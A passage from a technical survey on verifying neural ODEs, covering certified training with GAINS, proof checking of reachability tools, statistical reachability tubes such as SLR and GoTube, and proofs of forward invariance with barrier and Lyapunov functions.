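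The difficulty comes where paths split. Going backwards, GAINS may arrive at one node with several upper bounds for the same quantity, one from each path, and it has to replace them with a single linear function that lies above them all. Finding the best such function means checking every corner of the input box, and a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. GAINS instead uses the identity

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a),

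and applies the standard linear bound for ReLU. For example, if the bounds are z and −z for z between −1 and 1, their maximum is z + ReLU(−2z). The linear upper bound for ReLU(−2z) on this range is 1 − z, so the merged bound is the constant 1, which is the best possible here.

Zeqiri and colleagues compared this shortcut with a commercial optimiser that checked a sample of the corners. In up to 75 dimensions, the optimiser gave tighter bounds but took about 100,000 times as long. In higher dimensions, the shortcut was faster and also gave tighter bounds. Certifying one input can require hundreds of these merges, in up to 512 dimensions, so speed matters. Together, the graph and the shortcut reduce the running time from O(exp(d) + exp(T)) to O(d + T²·log²T), treating the smallest step as a constant.

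### What GAINS has certified

GAINS couldn't certify any images for normally trained models, so Zeqiri and colleagues also used it in training. *Certified training* minimises an upper bound on the worst loss a permitted perturbation can cause. Building the full graph for each training image would take too long, so the program samples up to eight paths. Early in training it favours paths close to the one the solver takes on the unperturbed image, and later it samples more widely from the graph.

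The table gives average accuracies over three training runs on the first 1,000 test images. "Attacked" is the accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack, and "proved" is the share of images for which GAINS proved that no permitted perturbation leads to a wrong label. The number after GAINS is the perturbation size used in training, on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 1.

| Images | Training | No attack | 0.10, attacked | 0.10, proved | 0.15, attacked | 0.15, proved |
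| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Standard | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Digits | On attacked images | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% | 88.3% | 0% |
| Digits | GAINS, 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 84.0% | 47.2% |
| Digits | GAINS, 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Clothing | Standard | 88.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clothing | On attacked images | 80.9% | 70.2% | 0% | 47.1% | 0% |
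| Clothing | GAINS, 0.11 | 75.1% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Clothing | GAINS, 0.16 | 71.5% | 64.0% | about 61% | 60.1% | 55.0% |

A perturbation of 0.1 is 25.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 13 times the change in NNVODE's main table of digit results. The neural ODE in these classifiers is also nonlinear and has 512 state variables, far more than any nonlinear neural ODE that the set-propagation tools handled. But the comparison isn't direct, because those tools verified models that weren't trained to be easy to verify. The zeros in the table suggest that much of the difference comes from this training, which lowers the accuracy on clean images by 3 to 7 points for digits and 13 to 17 for clothing.

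GAINS is still weak on CIFAR-10. The model classified 60.8% of unperturbed images correctly, and GAINS proved 57.1% of all images robust, but only to perturbations of up to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level.

Zeqiri and colleagues also attacked the solver's step sequence. Perturbations of 0.1 could change it for 98.9% of digit images after standard training and for 65% to 73% after certified training. A verifier that assumed the clean image's sequence would therefore usually miss some of the sequences the solver could take.

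The last experiments used PhysioNet, a set of 8,000 intensive care records with up to 48 hours of irregular measurements. A latent ODE had to predict a patient's last measurements without seeing the preceding 6, 12 or 24 hours. The model starts from the mean of the encoder's distribution instead of a random sample, so the verifier doesn't have to handle a distribution over hidden states. A prediction counts as robust if its worst error is less than 1.1 times the original error plus 0.01. The table gives results for models trained with perturbations of 0.2, which is 0.2 standard deviations for most of the measured quantities.

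| Hours ahead | Mean error, standard training | Mean error, GAINS | Proved at 0.05 | Proved at 0.10 | Proved at 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.474 | 0.576 | 99.8% | 93.1% | 70.5% |
| 12 | 0.499 | 0.529 | 98.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% |
| 24 | 0.512 | 0.537 | 99.1% | 89.4% | 50.5% |

Standard training gave no certified predictions here either. The high percentages for the six-hour forecast are less impressive than they look, because the definition of robustness allows larger changes when the original prediction is worse, and certified training raised the average error for that forecast by 22%.

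All of these certificates cover only the output of the restricted solver with its particular tolerance, smallest step and first step. They don't cover the exact solution of the learned equation, or the output of an ordinary adaptive solver using the same weights. This is reasonable for a classifier, because the user can deploy the same solver that GAINS verified. For a model of a physical system, a user who cares about the exact solution would also need a bound on the solver's error for every starting state.

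### Checking the verifiers

All of these proofs also depend on the verifier's code being correct. Reachability tools are large programs that rely on delicate floating-point arithmetic, so verifying their code would be very hard. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, check the tools' results instead. They take the idea from SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true. Modern SAT solvers output a proof that a small, verified program can check, so users don't have to trust the solver.

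Here the tool exports its Taylor model for each time step, and the checker repeats the Picard test described earlier for the spiral.

In one of Qian and Platzer's examples, the equation is x' = x², the starting state z lies between 1 and 1.25, and the step is 1/8. The polynomial is z + z²t and the claimed error is ±0.125. The checker squares the polynomial plus its error, integrates, and finds that the result differs from the polynomial by between −0.047 and 0.082. This is within the claimed error, so the step passes. The checker also confirms that the set at the end of each step fits inside the starting set of the next, and that the whole chain implies the safety requirement.

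Qian and Platzer express these arguments in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal logic for reasoning about differential equations. They prove that every Taylor model that passes the test with some margin can be proved correct in this logic. Their first checker builds the proof inside KeYmaera X, a theorem prover with a small trusted core, but it took 459 seconds to check 10 of the 10,001 steps in one benchmark. Their second is a compiled program written in the proof assistant Lean, where a single proof establishes that everything the program accepts is true. It checked complete proofs in 16 seconds to 31 minutes, although users also have to trust Lean's compiler.

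Qian and Platzer took ten safety problems from a yearly competition for reachability tools and extracted 17 certificates from the tools' solutions. The Lean checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. Eight of those nine failed the test at the first step. A rejected enclosure may still be correct, since the test is sufficient but not necessary. But the rejections led Qian and Platzer to enclosures that are definitely wrong.

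Flow* and the integration routine that JuliaReach uses have both produced incorrect bounds for x' = x². Flow* returned an upper bound that the true solution exceeds by about 1.3·10⁻⁷, and declared a system safe although one of the system's trajectories breaks the safety condition. The routine placed the solution starting at x = 1 below 1.142856 at time 1/8, without warning, but the exact value is 8/7, or about 1.142857.

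Flow* and JuliaReach also produced several of the neural ODE results in the earlier comparison of tools. Errors this small wouldn't change a verdict that holds by a wide margin, but nobody has shown that they are always this small.

The checkers can't yet test proofs about typical neural ODEs, because they accept only polynomial vector fields. A tanh network can be put in polynomial form by making each neuron an extra state variable. If y = tanh(wx + b), then y' = (1 − y²)·w·x', so the new variable's rate of change is a polynomial. But a network with 100 neurons would add 100 state variables, and the Lean checker has so far handled systems with at most seven.

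## Enclosures that hold with a stated probability

The verifiers described so far try to enclose every trajectory with certainty. Statistical verifiers instead simulate a random sample of trajectories and compute an enclosure that is correct with a stated probability, such as 99%. This avoids the wrapping effect, but the guarantee is narrower than that probability suggests.

### From a ball to a tube

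Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, proposed a method of this kind called *Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability*, or SLR. The starting set is a ball with centre x₀ and radius δ₀. For each of a list of times, SLR looks for a ball around the centre's own trajectory that contains all the other trajectories. Flow maps send boundaries to boundaries, so the starting state that ends up farthest from the centre's trajectory lies on the surface of the starting ball, and SLR only has to search there. (SLR can also stretch the coordinates to get a tighter ellipsoid, but the examples below use ordinary distance.)

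At each time, the method repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random point on the surface, simulates its trajectory, and records the distance d between that trajectory and the centre's.
2. It uses gradient descent to search nearby for a starting point that ends farther away, unless an earlier cap already covers the sampled point.
3. It draws a cap around each point it has visited. A cap is a patch of the surface that needs no further search.
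4. It stops when the caps are likely enough to include the worst starting point.

Let m be the greatest distance found so far and μ a tolerance slightly above 1. The final ball will have radius μ·m, so a cap may include only points that end within that distance. If the flow map stretches distances by at most a factor of λ inside the cap, the cap can have radius

r = (μ·m − d)/λ.

A point in the cap starts within r of the sampled point, so it ends within λr of where the sampled point ends, and at most d + λr = μ·m from the centre's trajectory.

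If cap i covers a share pᵢ of the surface, SLR takes the probability that at least one of N caps contains the worst point to be

1 − (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·…·(1 − p_N).

Sampling stops when the probability reaches 1 − γ, where γ is the accepted chance of error. If the ball then overlaps the unsafe region, the user can lower μ and continue sampling to get a smaller ball.

The spiral example starts from the disc of radius 0.1 around (1, 0), with μ = 1.1. At t = 1, every point from its boundary circle is 0.0905 from the centre's trajectory, and λ is 0.905, so each cap has radius 0.01 and covers 3.2% of the circle. Reaching 99% confidence takes 143 samples, and the resulting ball has radius 0.0995. Thirty-two evenly spaced points would cover the whole circle, and the enclosure would then be certain because λ is exact here.

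The usual starting square must first be enclosed in a disc, and safety can then no longer be proved. The smallest disc around the square includes states whose trajectories actually reach x₂ = 0.903, above the limit of 0.9.

### Why errors do not build up between steps

SLR computes each ball from trajectories that start at time 0, not from the previous ball, so a ball that is too large at t = 5 does not affect the ball at t = 6, and a program can compute the two in parallel. On the spiral, 143 samples are still enough at t = 10, because d, m and λ have all shrunk by the same factor. The ball then has radius 0.040, whereas the boxes had become uselessly large by that time.

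The solver's errors still accumulate along each simulated trajectory, and SLR doesn't bound them, so its result applies to the solver's output rather than the exact solution. SLR also uses interval arithmetic to bound λ, and for nonlinear fields this bound can become very loose. A looser bound makes the caps smaller, so the method needs more samples.

Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues report in *GoTube* (2022) that when they implemented SLR, its running time increased drastically even on the Dubins car, a simple model of a steered vehicle.

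### How GoTube estimates the stretching

GoTube, their replacement, drops the gradient searches and simulates large batches of samples in parallel. It also replaces the interval bound on λ with an estimate. Alongside each trajectory, it solves

F' = (∂f/∂x)·F,

starting with F equal to the identity matrix. F is the Jacobian of the flow map, and its norm λ is the factor by which the flow stretches very small distances around that sample.

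The stretching may be greater elsewhere in the cap, so GoTube also needs a number Δ that limits how fast λ changes from point to point. The stretching inside a cap of radius r is then at most λ + Δr, and the largest permitted cap satisfies (λ + Δr)·r = μ·m − d. The solution is

r = (−λ + √(λ² + 4Δ·(μ·m − d))) / (2Δ).

For example, with λ = 1, Δ = 10 and μ·m − d = 0.01, r is 0.0092, whereas it would be 0.01 if the stretching were the same everywhere.

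GoTube estimates Δ from pairs of random points. It divides the difference in λ for each pair by the distance between the points, and keeps the largest ratio in each group of pairs. It then fits a probability distribution to these maxima, adjusts it for sampling error and takes a high quantile. The result probably exceeds the largest ratio in another random group, but it doesn't bound the ratio for every pair. If the stretching changes sharply in a small region that the samples miss, Δ can be too low and the caps too large.

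### How many samples it takes

The table shows how many samples the stopping rule requires for 99% confidence if the flow stretches all directions equally, as the spiral does.

| Dimensions | μ = 1.1 | μ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 143 | 27 |
| 3 | 1,840 | 72 |
| 5 | 250,000 | 410 |
| 12 | 4·10¹² | 100,000 |

Gruenbacher and colleagues prove that, for SLR in general, the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. Raising the confidence level, 1 − γ, requires far fewer extra samples, because the number is proportional to the logarithm of 1/γ. Going from 99% to 99.99% confidence only doubles it.

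GoTube can stop much earlier when the flow stretches some directions more than others, because most points then end near the centre's trajectory and get large caps. But the stopping rule is weak in this case because it treats a cap's size as unrelated to its position, although the caps are smallest near the worst point, where d is largest.

Suppose a flow in 12 dimensions stretches one direction and shrinks all the others to almost nothing. With μ = 1.1, the rule gives 99% confidence after roughly 1,500 samples. But the ball contains every trajectory only if at least one sample ends at 1/1.1 of the true maximum distance or farther, and 1,500 random samples include such a point only 2% or 3% of the time. SLR's gradient searches would find the worst point, but GoTube has no such search. The convergence proofs avoid the problem by giving every sample the smallest possible cap, which requires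 far more samples.

### What the confidence level refers to

The vector field is fixed, and only the verifier's choice of samples is random. If the stopping rule is correct, a confidence of 99% means that at most 1% of the program's runs return a ball that is too small. It doesn't mean that the system has a 1% chance of leaving the ball.

SLR's claim applies to the worst point in the whole starting set, and λ is a proven bound. GoTube's published theorem is weaker because it defines the worst distance as the greatest among a finite set of points. Roughly, it means that if someone drew that many new starting points, all would probably end inside the ball.

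Random testing can give a similar guarantee. After 459 random simulations, we can be 99% confident that at most 1% of starting states end farther out than the farthest one simulated. This holds in any dimension and needs no estimate of stretching, but it doesn't limit how far out the remaining 1% can end. In the earlier spiral example with the lowered threshold, one starting state in 900 was unsafe, and it would take about 4,100 simulations to have a 99% chance of finding one.

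The confidence level also applies to each time separately. Gruenbacher and colleagues state that it holds for the whole tube, but this doesn't follow. With 1,000 time steps and γ = 0.01, different runs could fail at different steps, and perhaps no run would be right at every step. Setting γ to 0.00001 at each step would give 99% confidence for all the steps together, but would require about 2.5 times as many samples. Even then, the balls don't cover the moments between steps.

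### GoTube's own benchmarks

Gruenbacher and colleagues compared GoTube with four deterministic tools, including Flow* and their own earlier tool LRT-NG. With μ = 1.1 and 99% confidence, GoTube's tubes were the smallest or tied for smallest on three of five handwritten models over short time spans. On a model of a heart cell, its tube had almost 12 times the volume of LRT-NG's.

The results were much better for two neural controllers that balance a pole on a cart, a continuous-time recurrent network and a liquid time-constant network. The table gives the average enclosure volumes, with GoTube at 95% confidence. The other three tools produced no finite enclosure in any of these runs.

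| Controller | Time span | LRT-NG | GoTube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent | 1 s | 3.9·10⁻²⁷ | 8.8·10⁻³⁴ |
| Recurrent | 10 s | Blew up | 1.1·10⁻¹⁹ |
| Liquid | 0.35 s | 4.5·10⁻³³ | 4.9·10⁻³⁷ |
| Liquid | 10 s | Blew up | 8.7·10⁻²¹ |

Comparing volumes exaggerates the differences between enclosures when there are many dimensions. For the recurrent controller, which has 12 state variables, LRT-NG's volume at 1 second is over four million times GoTube's, but this corresponds to a radius only 3.6 times as large. It is more important that GoTube still produced a small enclosure at 10 seconds. On the Dubins car, the deterministic tools' enclosures exploded at about 20 seconds, while GoTube's stayed tight beyond 40 seconds, using 20,000 samples and an hour of computation.

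GoTube also produces tighter tubes than LRT-NG when the starting set is large. For a robot arm with a starting radius of 0.05, LRT-NG's tube over 2.5 seconds had about 230 times the volume of GoTube's. With a radius of 0.005, GoTube's tube was larger, with 3.5 times the volume of LRT-NG's over the first 3.5 seconds.

The largest model, a recurrent network with 16 state variables and a time horizon of 2 seconds, was one that none of the other tools could handle. These results show that GoTube returns small tubes where other tools fail, but they do not measure how often the tubes contain every trajectory. A tube slightly too small to contain them all would score better on volume than a correct one.

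### A less favourable comparison

GoTube did much worse than NNVODE, JuliaReach and Flow* in tests by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. It took about 106 seconds on the nonlinear spiral, 140 seconds on the fixed-point attractor over 10 time units, and 3,065.7 seconds on the cartpole over 2 time units. On the cartpole, it took nearly four times as long as NNVODE and 86 times as long as JuliaReach. GoTube also gave the largest enclosure in most cases, and the gap widened on more complex models.

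The settings explain part of the difference in size. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used μ = 1.5, so each ball's radius was 50% larger than the greatest distance in the sample. For the same samples, a 12-dimensional ball with μ = 1.5 has 41 times the volume of one with μ = 1.1. A ball also has the same width in every direction, so it fits a long, thin reachable set badly, whereas a zonotope or Taylor model can follow the set's shape.

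But a larger μ should make GoTube faster, so the larger μ can't explain the running times. Hardware may be one reason, since GoTube's developers ran it on a graphics processor, while the NNVODE study describes a desktop machine and lists no graphics processor. Limited tuning may be another reason, and may also have held back Flow* in the same comparison.

The benchmarks also suited deterministic tools. The cartpole's starting set was tiny and the run lasted only 2 seconds, so wrapping had little time to build up. GoTube's running time on the cartpole was nearly proportional to the time span, at 15 to 18 seconds per step of 0.01, so on longer runs it might overtake tools whose enclosures grow too large. Neither study tests this directly, because GoTube's developers didn't include JuliaReach and the NNVODE comparison stopped the cartpole at 2 seconds.

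GoTube returned no result for the linear spiral, although it should be an easy case for the method. A possible reason is that the formula for the cap divides zero by zero when the system is linear, because λ is then the same for every starting point and Δ is zero. A program can avoid this by using the simpler formula from SLR when Δ is zero.

### Is a small chance of error acceptable?

Neubauer (2023), in *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*, argues for statistical bounds in safety-critical systems. (Neubauer, GoTube's lead author, published that paper under the name Gruenbacher.) She says a deterministic enclosure is useless if it is too large, because it could overlap a region where a car would crash even though the controller always drives safely. In her Dubins car example, LRT-NG's tube overlaps a box of unsafe states that none of the simulated trajectories enters,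 while GoTube's tube stays clear of it. She accepts that the statistical guarantee is weaker, but says it allows faster and more accurate verification of much larger systems.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues object that bounds which hold only with some probability provide no formal guarantee. A loose deterministic enclosure may make a safe controller fail verification, but it won't make an unsafe one pass. A statistical verifier can pass an unsafe controller, and running it on many designs until one passes makes this mistake more likely.

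The size of γ seems to me the wrong thing to argue about.

Lowering the chance of error from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only three times as many samples. The assumptions behind that probability, which concern the estimated stretching, the stopping rule and the unbounded solver error, are harder to fix. Deterministic tools can also be wrong, as the faulty bounds from Flow* showed, but those errors are bugs that someone can find and correct.

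How the starting states arise also matters. If they come from ordinary disturbances, a failure that affects one state in a million may be tolerable. An attacker would look for such states, so a guarantee about randomly drawn states gives little protection against attacks.

### Using a tube to decide when an expert steps in

A tube can be useful even when it isn't used as a proof. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl et al., 2025) uses GoTube to train a novice controller to imitate an expert one. The novice learns more if it sometimes acts on its own, but the expert has to take over before things go wrong. Earlier methods such as LazyDAgger train a second network to predict when the novice will deviate too far from the expert.

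TubeDAgger computes a tube around the expert's trajectories before training starts. The expert takes over when the state's distance from the centre of the tube exceeds a set fraction of the radius, and hands control back when the distance falls below a smaller fraction. The gap between the two fractions prevents rapid switching. In a simple navigation task, the fractions were 0.7 and 0.2.

The table gives the average number of switches between novice and expert before the novice could solve each simulated task alone. EnsembleDAgger uses disagreement among several networks to decide when to switch.

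| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 242 | 220 | 187 |
| Half-cheetah | 536 | 109 | 84 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 2,327 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,426 | 284 | 32 |

An appendix gives different counts for the same tasks, but TubeDAgger has the fewest switches there too. Lemmel and colleagues say that novices trained with TubeDAgger performed as well as those trained with the other methods. This is true of the pendulums, but on the half-cheetah TubeDAgger's reward was 10% below LazyDAgger's and 15% below EnsembleDAgger's.

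The tubes used γ = 0.2, which gives only 80% confidence. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a poor tube leads to a badly timed intervention rather than a false claim of safety. Each tube took between ten minutes and three hours to compute, but only had to be computed once per task, while each training run took up to 15 minutes.

The method still depends on the choice of fractions. In one set of half-cheetah runs, switching at 0.5 and 0.8 of the radius gave a reward of 7,338, while switching at 0.9 and 1 gave −340. The program also has to track how far into the task the system is, to compare the state with the right part of the tube. A robot that does everything correctly but a few seconds late could appear to be outside the tube.

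## Proving that trajectories never leave a safe region

Reachable sets and statistical tubes follow the state forward in time, so a proof that uses them covers only a limited time span. One can also prove safety for all future times without computing a trajectory, because a trajectory can leave a region only by crossing its boundary. If the vector field doesn't point outwards at any point of the boundary, every trajectory that starts inside stays inside forever, and the region is called *forward invariant*.

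### A test on the boundary

To apply the test, we need a function that describes the region. For discs around the origin, we can use V(x) = |x|²/2, where |x| is the distance from the origin. Along a trajectory of the spiral, V changes at the rate

V' = x·Ax = −0.1·|x|²,

because the terms with 2 and −2 cancel. On a circle of radius r the rate is −0.1r², so every trajectory that touches the circle is moving inwards. Every disc around the origin is therefore forward invariant, and this one line of algebra covers all starting states in the disc and all later times.

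The general result is Nagumo's theorem, from 1942. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, apply it to neural ODEs. (This is a different Huang from the one who studied obscured gradients.) The theorem has two conditions that are easy to overlook:

- The equation must have only one solution from each state. In the earlier example x' = √|x|, the field is zero at the edge of the region x ≤ 0, yet a trajectory can leave by following t²/4.
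- The gradient of the function must not be zero on the boundary. If x' = 1 and V = x³ describes the region x ≤ 0, then V' = 3x² is zero at the edge, which seems to pass the test, but every trajectory leaves.

The test also shows how large a disturbance a region can tolerate. A disturbance of size w can raise V' on a circle of radius r by at most r·w, so the disc stays invariant if w is at most 0.1r. With the disturbance of 0.02 from the earlier safety example, every disc of radius 0.2 or more is still invariant.

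### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

For the spiral, V is a *Lyapunov function*. It is positive everywhere except at the resting point, the origin, and it decreases along every trajectory that starts elsewhere, so trajectories converge to the origin. Each set of states with V ≤ c is also forward invariant, meaning that trajectories that start in the set never leave it.

A *barrier function* h shows only that trajectories avoid the unsafe states. It is nonnegative in the safe region and negative outside, and it never becomes negative along a trajectory that starts in the safe region. If we remove the spiral's inward pull, h = 1 − |x|² stays constant along every trajectory, so the unit disc is still invariant even though trajectories no longer converge.

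Many methods require a condition throughout the safe region and not just on its edge, such as

h' ≥ −k·h

for some positive number k. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as the state gets closer. In the worst case h' = −k·h, so h decays like e^(−kt) and never reaches zero. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) notes that a condition of this kind can be sufficient for invariance without being necessary, so a safe region may fail it.

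### Where the difficulty goes

This method has no enclosures that can grow, but it requires finding a suitable function. In the safety example, the smallest disc centred on the origin that contains the starting square has radius 1.105, so it includes states above the limit of x₂ = 0.9. An ellipse centred on the origin is invariant under the spiral only if its long axis is at most 5% longer than its short one, so any invariant ellipse that contains the square reaches x₂ = 1.05 or higher, which is also above the limit. No box centred on the origin is invariant.

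One region that works looks like a snail shell. Its curved edge follows one full turn of the trajectory through the corner (1.1, −0.1), starting just above the square, and a straight edge joins the two ends of the turn. The field runs along the curved edge and crosses the straight edge inwards. The highest point of the region is at x₂ = 0.878, so the system is safe. But this shape came from the exact solution, which isn't available for a trained network. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) warns that some regions can't be made invariant by any controller, and that there is no clear way to choose a suitable region when the dynamics are learned.

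The second difficulty is checking the inequality. For a neural ODE, V' is the dot product of the gradient of V and the network's output, and it must be nonpositive at every point of a continuous boundary. Verifiers check this in three main ways.

An *SMT solver* takes a logical formula that describes the network and a violation of the inequality, and searches for real numbers that make the formula true. If it proves that none exist, the inequality holds everywhere. Mixed-integer programming can perform a similar check for ReLU networks. Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026) say in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* that both methods scale poorly with the number of state variables and the size of the network.

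A certificate that is a ReLU network has kinks where its derivative doesn't exist, so a verifier has to work through the linear pieces that meet the boundary. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) identifies listing all combinations of these pieces as the slowest step in an earlier method. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) timed SEEV, a recent tool of this type, on a satellite model with six state variables. It took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers of 8. With eight layers of 16 neurons, it had not produced a result after two hours.

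*Bound propagation* divides the boundary into small cells and bounds V' on each one, using interval arithmetic or CROWN's linear bounds. Each cell takes little computation even for a large network, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

*Sampling with a Lipschitz margin* computes V' only at sample points and bounds how fast it can change between them. On the spiral's unit circle V' is −0.1, and the Lipschitz constant of the field limits its change to about 4 per unit of distance. V' is therefore negative within 0.025 of each sample, so 126 evenly spaced samples prove that the disc is invariant. If the inward pull were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the proof would need about 1,260 samples. The number of samples also grows exponentially with the dimension, as it did for the grids of simulations.

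### FI-ODE: training a network to pass the test

Huang and colleagues choose V first and then train the network to satisfy the inequality. The training loss at a sampled state is zero if V falls there at the required rate or faster, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. The samples gradually concentrate on the boundary (for classifiers, on the region inside it). Zero loss at the samples doesn't prove that the inequality holds everywhere on the boundary, so a separate program covers the boundary with a grid and checks the neighbourhood of each grid point.

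The main experiment tests a controller for a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over without active control. The vehicle's equations are known and have three state variables, and only the controller is a neural network. The controller is meant to keep the state inside an ellipsoid, even if each of 11 physical parameters is wrong by up to 2%. The program learns the ellipsoid's shape along with the controller. The table shows how many trajectories from 1,000 starting states chosen by an attack stayed inside the ellipsoid, and what the program could prove.

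| Training | Stayed inside, exact parameters | Stayed inside, worst parameters | Proof for exact parameters | Proof for ±2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 58.0% | 50.4% | No | No |
| Basic Lyapunov training | 90.2% | 52.6% | No | No |
| With sampling near the boundary | 100% | 68.9% | Yes | No |
| With attacked states and parameters | 100% | 97.8% | Yes | No |
| With both | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes |

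The controller in the third row is proven to keep the vehicle inside the ellipsoid, but the proof assumes exact parameters. When the parameters are up to 2% off, the vehicle leaves the ellipsoid in 31% of the attacked runs.

Proving invariance took 3.1 seconds for exact parameters and 3,285 seconds for the ±2% range. For the second proof, the program needed a finer grid of states and had to split the ranges of four parameters.

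Huang and colleagues also certified image classifiers that are themselves neural ODEs. The state is ten nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, one for each class, and all start equal. The image enters the vector field as a constant input. The safe region contains the states where the correct class has the largest number, and its boundary is where another class ties with it. If the field points inwards everywhere on this boundary, the state can't move into the region of a wrong class.

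The proof has to cover altered images as well. The network's layers are built so that changing the image by a distance ε changes the field by at most ε, and V' by at most √2·ε. So it is enough for V' to be at most −√2·ε on the whole boundary for the original image. This is efficient because the grid has to cover only the ten-dimensional state, however many pixels the image has.

The method proved 95.8% of handwritten digits robust to changes of up to 0.1, and 81.7% robust to changes of up to 0.2. These distances measure the change to the whole image. A change of 0.1 to every pixel, which GAINS allowed, can amount to 2.8 on this measure. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.141, the classifier had 78.3% accuracy on clean images and 67.5% under attack, and the method proved 42.3% of images robust. Without the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, clean accuracy rose to 82.8%, but no images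 were certified.

The grid for ten classes had 41 million points. The check with Lipschitz bounds took 2.8 seconds, presumably per image, and certified 33.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. CROWN's tighter bounds raised the certified share to the 42.3% above but took 240 seconds. A coarser grid of 367,000 points certified no images. This kind of grid looks infeasible for problems with a hundred classes.

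Yang, Jia and colleagues (2023) also train neural ODE classifiers with barrier functions in *Certifiably Robust Neural ODE with Learning-Based Barrier Function*, but their guarantee is a statistical one about how well robustness generalises.

### Correcting the network while it runs

Huang and colleagues prove a property of a network with fixed weights. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, instead change some of the weights or inputs during use whenever the model is about to break a constraint.

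Suppose the spiral must stay at or below x₂ = 0.7. The barrier function is h = 0.7 − x₂, so the condition h' ≥ −k·h becomes x₂' ≤ k·(0.7 − x₂). At the state (−0.5, 0.6), the spiral has x₂' = 0.94, but with k = 1 the condition allows at most 0.1. The velocity is linear in the matrix entries, so the smallest change that meets the condition is easy to find. This change replaces the second row of A, (−2, −0.1), with (−1.31, −0.93). The solver takes its next step with the new row, and the program then repeats the calculation from the original weights.

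In a neural ODE the last layer usually has no activation function, so the velocity is also linear in that layer's weights. Finding the smallest correction is therefore a *quadratic program*, a standard optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Solution time grows with the cube of the number of adjustable weights, so Xiao and colleagues usually adjust only some of them.

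Because the velocity isn't linear in the weights of earlier layers, the method treats those weights as extra state variables and controls their rates of change. Differentiating the barrier condition once more gives an inequality linear in those rates, and a further term pulls the weights back towards their trained values. The method can also adjust an external input if that input enters the vector field linearly.

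The first experiment used a nonlinear spiral with two forbidden discs in its path. The ordinary neural ODE entered a disc, while every corrected version stayed out. The corrections made the model 2 to 19 times slower, depending on the layer and the number of weights. Over 100 trained models, the mean squared error was 0.44 with the corrections and 0.49 without them. BarrierNet, an earlier method that also solves a quadratic program, had the same error of 0.44 when placed inside the neural ODE.

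Two larger models predicted the motion of simulated walking robots with 17 state variables, each with an upper and a lower limit. The ordinary neural ODE's predictions went outside the limits by up to 1.78, while the corrected one's stayed within them with about the same prediction error.

In the last experiment, a neural ODE steers a car past a slower one using noisy distance measurements from a laser scanner. The program corrects the 100 measurements but does not change the weights. The table gives results from 100 simulated cases. The safety margin is the squared distance to the other car minus the squared safe distance, so a negative value means a collision.

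| Method | Trajectory error | Safety margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural ODE | 0.46 | −17.26 |
| Safety filter | 0.96 | 24.60 |
| BarrierNet | 0.34 | 7.69 |
| Corrected inputs | 0.36 | 1.83 |

The corrected car stayed safe without keeping much more distance than necessary. But the program got both cars' positions and speeds from other sensors, and it used a known model of how the car moves. The guarantee depends on those measurements and that model being right, so it doesn't show that the car is safe with only a noisy scanner.

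### When the corrections are too cautious, too late or impossible

The number k determines how early the corrections start. In the example at (−0.5, 0.6), k = 1 forces a large change while the state is still 0.1 below the limit. With k = 10, the condition allows a velocity of 1.0, so no change is needed. A small k therefore corrects the model more than safety requires. Xiao and colleagues found it hard to tune such numbers by hand when there are many constraints, so they learned them in a second stage of training.

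A large k can make the correction come too late, because the program acts only once per step. At (−0.5, 0.65) the spiral's x₂' is 0.935. With k = 20 the condition allows values up to 1.0, so the program changes nothing, and an Euler step of 0.1 takes x₂ to 0.74, past the limit of 0.7. With k = 10 the program lowers the velocity to 0.5, and the step ends exactly at the limit.

Xiao and colleagues say their method also guarantees the constraints between time steps. Their theorem proves this on the assumption that the inequality holds at every moment, but their algorithm solves the quadratic program only once per step and keeps the weights fixed until the next. To cover the algorithm, the guarantee would need a limit on the step size, which they don't derive. Short steps probably make this gap harmless in their experiments.

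Proofs about fixed networks have a similar problem, because a solver can step out of an invariant region. Euler's method did this on the spiral with a step of 0.1, and it keeps the state in the unit disc only if its steps are no longer than about 0.05.

Sometimes no correction exists. A car travelling at 18 m/s that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, so if it is 10 metres from a wall, every permitted command leads to a crash. A correction always exists if the forbidden region doesn't move and the program can set the velocity freely, because the program can then make the state stop. Xiao and colleagues prove that a correction exists by assuming that the adjustable quantities have no limits. This is reasonable for a network's weights, but not for brakes, whose force is limited. Their method also needs smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

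### Building the region into the model

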